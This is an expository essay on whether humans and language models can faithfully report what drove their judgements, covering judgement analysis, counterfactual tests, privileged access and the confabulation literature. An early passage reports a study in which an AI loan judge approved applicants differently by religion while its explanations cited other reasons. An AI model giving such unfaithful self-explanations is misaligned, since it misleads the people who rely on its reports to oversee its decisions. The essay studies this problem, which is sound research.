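# Can learned systems report which evidence drove their judgements?

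## What it means to report the evidence behind a judgement

People can usually say what they based a judgement on, and psychologists have been checking since the 1970s how often they are right. Suppose a loan officer turns down an application and cites the applicant's debts. That may be the real reason, but someone who goes through a few hundred of the officer's files might find that debt made little difference to the outcome and address mattered a great deal. In that case, if the officer believed the explanation, psychologists would call it a *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons.

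Computer scientists now ask the same thing about language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, act as the loan officer. In one case, it read two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one and approved the other, and neither explanation cited religion. When it refused, the model called the applicant's ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem. When it approved, it judged that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a small but highly statistically significant effect. Where the sentence about religion flipped the decision, the model cited religion as a reason in 12.4 per cent of its responses.

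### Neural networks and language models

A language model is a neural network, which turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. The numbers the layers produce for a particular input are the network's *activations*. The arithmetic also depends on a second set of numbers, the parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. During training, an automatic procedure makes small adjustments to the parameters, over a huge number of examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

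A language model takes in text, split into words and fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each word or fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Many models write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a *chain of thought*. These steps are output like the rest of the text, and Arcuschin and colleagues treat them that way rather than as a transcript of the model's thinking.

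*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples, such as a thousand past loan decisions. This changes the model's parameters, so what it learns can shape its answers without appearing in the text it is given.

### Faithful, plausible, grounded

A *cue* is a piece of the input that may influence a judgement, such as the debts, the address or the sentence about religion. Its *revealed weight* is how strongly it influenced the judge's choices, as estimated from those choices. Its *reported weight* is how strongly the judge says it did. A *self-explanation* is an AI judge's own statement of why it gave an answer.

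A report is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what actually drove the behaviour, and *plausible* to the extent that it sounds reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and supplies an explanation, which the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the program. They also reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings can only measure plausibility. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will be wrong about some inputs.

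The warning applies strongly to language models, which can write fluently on almost any topic. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people often found models' explanations of their own answers persuasive, even when the answers were wrong.

Even a faithful report can be right for the wrong reason. A loan officer might follow the bank's manual out of habit, without knowing how he decides, and recite the manual when asked. His account would be accurate, but he would have given the same one if he had judged applicants by their shoes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore adds a second requirement, *grounding*, which means that the process the report describes must cause the report. The paper uses *introspection* only for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

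Some researchers require more than accuracy and grounding. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds two criteria to these. The model must not infer its own state by rereading what it has already written, and its report must come from a representation of the internal state, not just from the state itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) defend a requirement much like the second with the example of a trivial rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The rule's report would be accurate and have the right cause, yet few people would say that the rule monitors itself.

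Even the lower standard is hard to meet. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that when a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation is a separate computation that starts from the question and the answer. This computation need not use whatever produced the answer. If a cue changed the answer but the explanation leaves it out, the omission doesn't show whether the explaining computation ignored the cue or used it without naming it.

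### Weights from many choices

To tell whether a report is faithful, a researcher needs an independent account of what drove the judgement. The researcher can get one by collecting many judgements from the same judge and fitting a regression, a formula that predicts the judgements from the cues. Psychologists call this judgement analysis, and it goes back to Brunswik's lens model. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* explains that the model describes the world and the judge with comparable formulas, which use the same clinical features to predict what happens to patients and what the clinician will say.

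*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to 28 Irish general practitioners. Each doctor read 34 versions of one fictional patient, a 45-year-old man with chronic back pain, and rated the severity of each version from 1 to 6. The versions differed only in five cues, each on a scale from 1 to 100: mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. A separate regression for each doctor found the weighted sum of the five cues that came closest to that doctor's ratings, and the researchers rescaled the weights to show each cue's share. The doctors weighted the cues very differently, with one putting 98 per cent of the weight on current pain and another putting 90 per cent on mobility. The median R², the share of the variation in a doctor's ratings that the five cues account for, was 0.80. The remaining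 variation comes from inconsistency or from something the formula leaves out.

When the judge chooses between two options instead of rating one, researchers use logistic regression. Let *d* be the weighted sum of the differences between options A and B on each cue. The probability of choosing A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), and the fitted weights are those that make the judge's actual choices most probable. Atkinson and colleagues recover a language model's weights from its choices in this way. They then ask the model to state its weights as numbers, average the answers over several trials, and measure faithfulness as the correlation between the stated and recovered weights.

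A correlation can overstate how accurate a report is. In an invented example, someone judging flats considers their size, light and noise, all measured in comparable units.

| Cue | Revealed weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Light | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Noise | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Subtracting each column's average (0.33 and 0.37) from its entries, multiplying the results row by row and adding the products gives 0.213. Dividing this by the square root of 0.407 × 0.207, the two columns' sums of squared deviations, gives a correlation of about 0.74. That looks fairly high, but the report lists light as the most important cue, when size mattered far more.

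The mistake matters when someone uses the report to predict the judge's choices, which is the idea behind the simulatability measures that researchers apply to language models. Suppose two flats are equally noisy, but A is one unit larger and B is one unit lighter. The revealed weights give *d* = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which favours A, but the reported weights give 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which favours B. Someone relying on the report would therefore predict B, though the judge is more likely to pick A. It would take a fair number of choices to expose the error, because if these are the weights of a logistic regression, the judge picks A about 62 per cent of the time, while the report implies a little under half.

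Even a perfect correlation between reported and revealed weights would not show that the report is accurate. A judge who added 0.2 to each true weight might report 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. These correlate perfectly with the revealed weights, but the last one gives noise a positive weight when its true weight is −0.1.

The revealed weights can be wrong too. If larger flats in the set are always brighter by the same amount, the choices fix only the sum of the weights on size and light, 1.1. The weights in the judge's mistaken report have the same sum, so on size and light the report would fit the choices as well as the truth. Experimenters avoid this by varying the cues independently, which is one reason for using invented patients and flats. Choices also can't reveal the weight of a cue that never varies. The fictional patient was 45 in all 34 versions, so the study can't show how the doctors weigh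 age.

Interacting cues cause a subtler problem. Suppose a judge cares about light only in large flats, half the flats are large, and light and dark flats are evenly mixed across both sizes. A regression that adds up the cues will give light half the weight it has in a large flat, which is wrong for every flat. Adding a term for each pair of cues would help, but nine cues make 36 pairs. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had nine cues and 100 choices from each person, and they assumed that there were no interactions. Their further checks suggest that this assumption did little damage.

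A more basic problem is that a formula can predict a doctor's judgements accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking at the time. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* includes this caveat about its own use of the method.

### One judgement with a cue changed

The other way is to take a single case, change or remove one cue, and see whether the judgement changes. This is the *counterfactual test*, which the pair of loan applications illustrated. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a simple automatic version, in which a program inserts an adjective before a randomly chosen noun, or an adverb before a verb. If the model's answer changes but its explanation of the new answer does not mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

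The test suits language models because a researcher can run the same model on the second version with no memory of the first, which is impossible with a loan officer. But Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and that deleting a comma can change the result. Careful studies therefore measure effects over many pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues compare how often a cue turns a refusal into an approval with how often it does the reverse, since chance flips should go both ways about equally. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen some wrong option X, and defined the effect as the rate of answering X with the sentence minus the rate without it. The subtraction accounts for the models choosing X about 22 per cent of the time anyway. Adding the sentence raised the rate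 by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models.

Edits can also produce cases that no judge would ever meet. The loan application with the extra sentence on religion belonged to a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, a combination that Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. The same problem arises in a related technique, which measures a cue's importance to a trained model by shuffling its values among the cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) mentions that such shuffling can create retired children. The model then has to extrapolate to people unlike any in its training data, and its judgements of them may reveal little about how it treats real people. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), the measure misleads when the cues are correlated and the model is flexible. So varying cues independently helps the regression,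 but the cases become less realistic as the experimenter recombines cues more freely.

A counterfactual test can also miss a real cause. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid tax bill, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to matter when tested separately. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that such tests systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls this redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks.

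When an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, Herrewijnen and colleagues say one can take this as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. It is some evidence, but if either of two cues is enough for a decision, an applicant who is told "because of your bankruptcy" has heard something true, and only deleting both cues together would show it. A changed answer is therefore much stronger evidence about whether the credited words mattered than an unchanged one.

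### Three routes to an accurate report

Suppose instead that the judge of flats correctly reports that size mattered most. Morris and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge could have reached this answer. The judge may have access to the weighing process itself, may remember repeatedly picking large flats and infer that size mattered, or may know that people who rent flats want space. Morris and colleagues compare the first to hearing a song in your head, and the second to inferring that a song is in your head because you have been humming it.

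The report sounds the same in all three cases, but an observer can help to separate them. The observer sees all the judge's choices and estimates the judge's weights. The observer has roughly the same general knowledge as the judge and can draw the same conclusions from the choices, but cannot look inside the judge. If the observer is as accurate as the judge, the judge's accuracy is no evidence of access to the process behind the choices. If the judge is more accurate, the judge has *privileged access*, which is information about oneself that an equally able observer of the same behaviour lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an everyday example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to rely on how you look or what you say.

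Morris and colleagues ran the comparison with people. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) does the same with language models. A model writes a sentence at a high or low temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, and then judges which it was. Other models judge the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. Models can get this right, which looks like introspection, but the other models could also tell the temperature from the text, and according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* the model that wrote the sentence had no advantage. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that results across other tasks are mixed.

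Two people can reach the same answer by different means, so a tie does not prove that the judge was guessing from the outside. If the judge does better, the reason may be a memory of flat-hunting years ago, or a private theory ("I could never live in a small place") that happens to be true, rather than access to the process. Morris and colleagues think such memories or theories are unlikely to explain their results in full, but they do not claim to have excluded them.

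An experimenter can sometimes block the third route altogether by giving the judge weights that nobody could guess. With a language model, this can be done by fine-tuning. Atkinson and colleagues trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine, using randomly generated weights for price, noise and other attributes. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked for the weights in a fresh conversation, where the model had no earlier choices to read. Common sense about washing machines can't reveal random weights, so an accurate report has to draw on something that the training left in the network. That could be the process that makes the choices or a separately stored fact about them, which is again the question of grounding.

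## How people explain their judgements afterwards

Psychologists can't give people random preferences by fine-tuning, so they need other ways to learn where people's explanations come from. One way is to change a cue, ask people what influenced them, and ask outsiders the same question. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used experiments of this kind to argue that people explaining their own judgements mostly guess at a plausible cause, as an outsider would. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this is right.

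### The argument of 1977

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often miss a cue's influence on their answer, even when they remember both the cue and the answer. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words and later name things such as a detergent. They expected students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" to be more likely to name Tide. On average, the eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

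People also credit cues that made no difference. In another of the studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the mess in the baby's crib. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased its emotional impact.

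Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part and asked them how likely each pair was to influence an answer. These guesses correlated with what the participants had said about their own answers, but both the guesses and the participants' reports had a slightly negative correlation with the true effects. The researchers therefore saw no need to suppose that the participants had introspected.

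Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgements using theories about what usually causes what, which they mostly share with others in their culture. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. On this view, people produce accurate and inaccurate explanations in the same way, and the accurate ones are right because the theory happens to fit the case. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know better than observers what they themselves are attending to, feeling and planning, but doubted that people can observe how a cue produced a judgement.

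The error rates in these studies are weak evidence about everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admitted that they had picked badly, since most of the cues they expected to matter had no effect and their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

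In the best-known of the experiments, researchers asked 52 passers-by, under the guise of a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. A study of 378 people with four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

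Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, take up an objection to this experiment from a 1978 reply by Smith and Miller. Suppose that shoppers compare each pair with the one before and prefer the newer pair unless it is worse. Since no pair is worse, anyone who goes from left to right ends up choosing the last one. Position then matters only because it sets the order in which people look. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had influenced her unconsciously. They conclude that the shoppers were right to deny an effect of position and to mention quality, since they were comparing quality. The interviewers never asked the shoppers whether they had used such a rule.

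This defence seems to me only half successful, to borrow the first person for a judgement that the evidence supports.

The order mattered by the counterfactual test, since many people would have picked a different pair if they had gone through the stockings the other way. No pair was better than the others, so quality cannot explain why people favoured the last one. The shoppers' explanations were therefore wrong about what made the difference, but the study does not show whether they could have described how they compared the pairs. It also does not show how well people explain a choice when they have a good reason for it, because these shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair.

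*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) generalises the objection, arguing that sceptics mistake the causes of a decision process for the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This defends introspection, but it also means that someone could describe her deliberation perfectly and still be unable to say which evidence drove the result.

### Outsiders who only guess

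Nisbett and Wilson report a fuller comparison with outsiders, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five cues: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how the cues had influenced each judgement. A separate group, who saw no file, only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

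The true effect of a cue was the difference in average judgement between readers whose file contained it and readers whose file did not.

| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where common sense is a good guide. The outsiders did just as well there, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson thought the two groups agreed too closely to have reached their answers by different means.

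The correlations are less decisive than they look because each compares averages for just five cues, so one unusual cue can change it a great deal. Averages also hide what only the reader could know. An outsider may guess correctly that good credentials impress most people, but only the reader could know that they did not impress her. Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies, and their reanalysis of this one found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of access.

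Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that kept participants from observing them. An experimenter sees an effect by comparing groups, but each participant sees only one version of the materials. In the word-pair study, about 20 of every 100 students who had learned a pair gave the target answer, but about 10 would have given it anyway. If learning a pair stopped nobody from giving the target, those 10 were right to deny any influence, and nobody can tell which 10 they were. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by dividing, for each target word, the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pair had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so the students as a group missed the influence on some words and greatly exaggerated it on others, which uncertainty about individuals does not explain.

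Late questioning is a more serious problem for some of the studies than for others. Newell and Shanks want researchers to ask during a decision or as soon as possible afterwards, before people forget. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, insomniacs took a dummy pill that they were told caused alertness. They reported falling asleep 28 per cent faster, and the researchers thought this was because they had blamed their restlessness on the pill instead of on their worries. When interviewed after the experiment, the insomniacs credited things like an exam that had gone well, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it. They may have been wrong about this, but they were recalling what they had thought while falling asleep on earlier nights. The objection applies much less to the stocking and word-pair studies, because participants were questioned immediately.

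It is also unclear what would count as a correct report of a process. An acquaintance told Nisbett and Wilson that he had retrieved his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname. They replied that this was an intermediate result, not the process itself. If every accurate report can be reclassified this way, no report could refute their position, and Smith and Miller complained that it was unfalsifiable. Ten years later, Peter White's *Knowing More About What We Can Tell* (1988) raised the same problem, questioned the notion of a process and argued that unambiguous tests of access are hard to devise.

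The strong claim that people know no more than observers has not held up. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could, and Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. Morris and colleagues found in 2025 that people can report their weights fairly accurately, which is also evidence against the strong claim.

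Newell and Shanks go further and find little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions at all. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness weaken the case for such influences, but think the review understates the evidence for them. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accept the criticism of an intelligent unconscious, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences do not exist. Replying to critics in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell grant that the knowledge people report may have been constructed after the decision, and that even knowledge reported at the time may not have caused it, so an accurate report may still lack grounding.

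### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Experiments on *choice blindness* avoid the problem of group averages, because the experimenter knows what each person chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected face instead.

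Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the switches at the time. The figure rises to no more than about a quarter if it includes suspicions reported only afterwards. In the other cases, participants explained why they preferred a face they had turned down moments before. Some gave reasons that could not have applied to their real choice. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wore none. In interviews afterwards, 84 per cent of those asked said they would have noticed such a switch.

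The same group later repeated the trick in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams and said which they preferred. The researchers then secretly turned over the jars, each of which had a second compartment containing the other jam, and asked shoppers to explain their preference while tasting more from the jar they had "chosen". Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches in this study, which also included teas. In another study, the researchers secretly changed voters' answers to a political survey, and the voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

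Choice blindness is rare when the options are familiar, such as known brands, according to Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) in *People confabulate with high confidence*. They also cite a study in which participants noticed far more of the switches when the experimenter seemed incompetent or struggled with a fake computer fault. Choice blindness therefore seems to come partly from reasonable trust in the experimenter.

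When people explain a choice they did not make, the reasons they give cannot be the reasons for their real choice, so these explanations are confabulations in a way that the stocking explanations may not be. It is less clear whether people also make up their explanations of ordinary choices. Rebouillat and colleagues report that linguistic analyses have failed to distinguish explanations of switched choices from explanations of real ones. People may make up both kinds in the same way, but the similarity does not establish this, because a faithful explanation can use the same words as a merely plausible one.

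### The shovel and the chicken shed

Split-brain patients are an older and more dramatic example. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left half controls speech. An experimenter can therefore show a picture on the left side so that only the right half, which usually cannot describe it, receives it.

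Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a well-known case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken claw to the left half of a young patient's brain and a snow scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and to a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga took this as evidence of an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain, which produces explanations for actions without access to their causes.

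The wider conclusion rests on a handful of unusual patients with long histories of epilepsy. The patient may also have been giving his best guess, without having felt that he knew the reason. Researchers also dispute how completely the operation divides the mind. In *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in their visual field and where it was, but who could not compare pictures on opposite sides. If some information reaches speech in this way, researchers cannot assume that a patient's speaking half has no information about what the other half saw. Even a complete division would show only that people can invent reasons when they have no access to the real ones, not how often people with intact brains do so.

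### False feedback about a decision

Rebouillat and colleagues tried to measure how much the real decision still contributes when people accept a false account of it. Thirty participants watched a superimposed face and spiral and chose which to attend to. The two images pulsed in alternation, so they produced different electrical activity in the brain, which the researchers recorded through electrodes on the scalp. A program used these recordings to work out which image the participant was attending to. It then displayed that image as feedback on 75 per cent of trials and the other image on 25 per cent. Participants knew that the feedback could be deceptive. After all the false feedback and a third of the true feedback, they reported which image they had chosen and how confident they were.

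Their reports matched the program's reading on 71 per cent of trials after true feedback and on 57 per cent after false feedback. Errors in the reading cannot explain this gap, because the researchers had decided in advance which trials would have false feedback. Reports also varied with the participants' brain signals. The more clearly the signals had favoured one image, the more often the reports matched the reading, and people agreed with false feedback most often when the signals had been weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine traces of their decision with outside information, and rely on the outside information when the traces are unreliable.

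The researchers also found that confidence was misleading after false feedback. After true feedback, confident reports matched the program's reading 80 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for unconfident ones. After false feedback, the figures were 46 and 66 per cent. This result is less secure than the others because the program was correct only about 78 per cent of the time in training trials, where the researchers knew the right answer. Whenever it misread a participant on a "false" trial, the feedback showed the image the participant had really chosen, and anyone who confidently agreed was counted as confabulating. Such trials would produce some of the reversal even if nobody had been fooled. The researchers found that the program's mistakes in practice trials were not associated with weaker signals, which supports the link between weak signals and false reports but does not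 remove the problem with confidence.

The participants reported what they had chosen but not why. The experiment therefore helps explain why people accept a switched photograph, but it does not show where they get their reasons for preferring it.

### Why people trust their own explanations

When people guess at the reasons for their own judgements, they rarely feel that they are guessing. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people confuse knowing private facts, such as what they were feeling, with knowing how they reached a judgement. People seldom learn from experience that they are wrong. An insomniac who blames stress, for example, can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well in the most stressful week of the year, he can conclude that the stress wore him out.

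The psychologist Emily Pronin calls the resulting overconfidence the *introspection illusion*. People give great weight to their own thoughts and feelings when they assess themselves, but judge others by what they do. Pronin and her colleagues use this to explain the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. A loan officer who wonders whether he is prejudiced may search his thoughts, find no hostility, and conclude that he isn't, though he would judge a colleague by whom the colleague had turned down.

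Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, found that people discount others' thoughts even when they have access to them. Observers who were given the thoughts of the person they were judging still showed the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. Participants also said that they should rely on introspection to assess their own bias, but that their peers should not. They stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after being taught how much of judgement happens outside awareness.

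## How accurately people report the weights they used

Most of the experiments described so far concern a single cue whose influence people missed or imagined. In many judgements, though, people know which cues they are using. A loan officer may readily admit to considering an applicant's debts, income and address, but find it harder to say how much each one counted. Judgement analysis estimates these weights from the officer's decisions, so researchers have used it since the 1970s to check the weights people report.

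### Stating weights and recognising them

In a typical study, the judge decides a long series of cases and then divides 100 points among the cues to show how much each one mattered. The researcher fits a regression to the decisions and correlates its weights with the points. In 1971 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noted "serious discrepancies" between the two, with judges giving too many points to minor cues and too few to major ones. The following year, Slovic and his colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.34 between the points and the regression weights for 13 stockbrokers selecting shares. According to Newell and Shanks's review of this work, the accepted conclusion was that judges have poor insight into their own weights.

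Reilly and Doherty used a different test in a 1989 paper and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). They drew each judge's weights as a profile and asked the judge to pick it out from an array of profiles. The judges did so well that Reilly and Doherty wrote in the earlier paper of an "astonishing degree of insight". Yet the correlations between the same people's stated and revealed weights were as unimpressive as in many earlier studies.

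Some of those judges had recognised the profile of their stated weights by remembering particular numbers, such as having given one cue 2.5 points. Harries and colleagues made this much less likely in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) by waiting ten months before testing recognition. Their 32 British general practitioners had made prescribing decisions for 130 invented patients, each described by 13 cues such as age and cholesterol level. Each doctor later looked at 12 bar charts of revealed weights, one of them the doctor's own, and chose the three that seemed closest. The doctors included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. With charts of the weights they had stated, they scored 50 per cent. These results are modest, about what a group would score if three in ten doctors knew their own chart for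 certain and the rest guessed.

People might recognise their weights more easily than they can state them for several reasons. A doctor who knows only that she takes unusual notice of cholesterol can rule out many of the charts. To state her weights, she has to give all 13 cues a number on a scale she never uses when treating patients. Newell and Shanks add that she does this only once, after the last case, whereas the regression draws on every decision. She may also misunderstand the question and say how much a cue matters medically rather than how much it affected her judgements.

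Invented cases can themselves create a mismatch between stated and revealed weights. Overweight patients often have high blood pressure, so in practice a doctor can rely on either sign. If researchers make the two vary independently, a doctor who switches between them will have a moderate revealed weight for each, but may sincerely rate both as very important. Reilly and Doherty found closer agreement between stated and revealed weights when the cases kept real-life correlations.

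Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare a statistician's regression model of a judge with the judge's own account, and that either may be wrong. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues analysed a formula as if it were one of the human judges. The formula used seven cues to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place, but the standard analysis detected only five. An accurate list of all seven would therefore have looked like the common human error of claiming to use more cues than one does.

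These objections weaken the case for poor insight but don't refute it. In Reilly and Doherty's studies, revealed weights predicted new judgements better than stated weights in almost every case, so the stated weights left out something that affected the judgements. Other ways of asking may recover some of what was left out. Researchers questioned 19 flight instructors in structured interviews, and for 12 of them, the policies they described predicted their judgements better than regression weights did.

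### A hundred choices between homes

Early studies generally assumed that every judge weighs all the cues and adds them up. But someone looking for a flat may consider only its size. Morris and colleagues designed a task that allows for such shortcuts. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described both homes on nine cues, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but did not mention that they would have to describe it.

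Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each cue, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. They also said how well each of three shortcuts described their choices:

- deciding on a single cue
- giving the same weight to every cue they considered
- noting which home was better on each cue, but not by how much, so that a lead of 400 square feet counts no more than a lead of 10

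People can give the cues different weights, weigh them equally or use only one, and in each case they can consider or ignore the size of the differences between the options, which makes six possible methods. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and calculated how probable each method was, penalising more flexible ones. They then averaged the weights from the six fits, giving more influence to the more probable methods. Across all the studies, only 40 per cent of participants gave every cue its own weight and considered the size of the differences.

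The first study gave everyone the same pairs of homes, and the next generated new pairs for each person. Another used real films, with cues such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. After exclusions, each study had between 235 and 251 participants. The correlations below are between each person's nine reported weights and their nine revealed weights, averaged over people.

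| Choices | Mean correlation | Mean correlation without people who used one cue | Named the whole method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

People who used one cue could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, so it matters that the correlations stay high without them. They did not need to know that it was the only cue they used, because the researchers used the fitted methods to decide how much each form of answer should count. Morris and colleagues say that other ways of combining the answers gave similar results. People who used one cue made up about half of the participants in the home studies and 15 per cent in the film study.

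People could also get a high correlation just by knowing which cues they had ignored. The researchers tested this by looking only at the three cues each person weighted most heavily. The mean correlations were then 0.71 and 0.80 for homes but only 0.42 for films. A correlation over three cues is very noisy for any one person, but the averages suggest that people choosing homes knew more than which cues they had ignored.

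People were worse at naming their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent chose the right one of six, well above the 17 per cent or so expected from guessing, but most people were wrong about at least one shortcut. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the analysis, which did not always identify the right shortcuts even for simulated choosers whose method the researchers knew. Still, it seems that someone can know size mattered most without knowing whether they compared homes by how much larger one was or only by which was larger.

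Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers tested predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability and how well people thought they knew themselves.

Morris and colleagues also described the home task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them, while senior academics expected only 0.32. However, the scientists expected 36 per cent of people to name their own method correctly, which was almost exactly the true figure for homes.

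### Paid observers of the same choices

High correlations do not show how people knew their weights, so Morris and colleagues recruited observers for the first home study and the film study and matched each with one original participant. The observer saw the same pairs, learned after seven seconds which option that participant had picked, and pressed the same button. After 100 choices, the observer answered the same questions on the participant's behalf. Unlike the original participants, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

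The observers still did worse, with mean correlations lower by 0.17 for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 for films (about 0.32). The original participants were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the whole method correctly, but this difference only just reached statistical significance in each study. The evidence that participants have an advantage over observers is therefore much stronger for weights than for methods.

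An observer can estimate someone's weights quite well from common sense and the person's choices, at least for choices about homes. The participants' additional accuracy is evidence of privileged access, but only relative to an ordinary person who watches them choose. A statistician could recover the weights from the same choices, as the researchers did, though the observers could not do so by eye.

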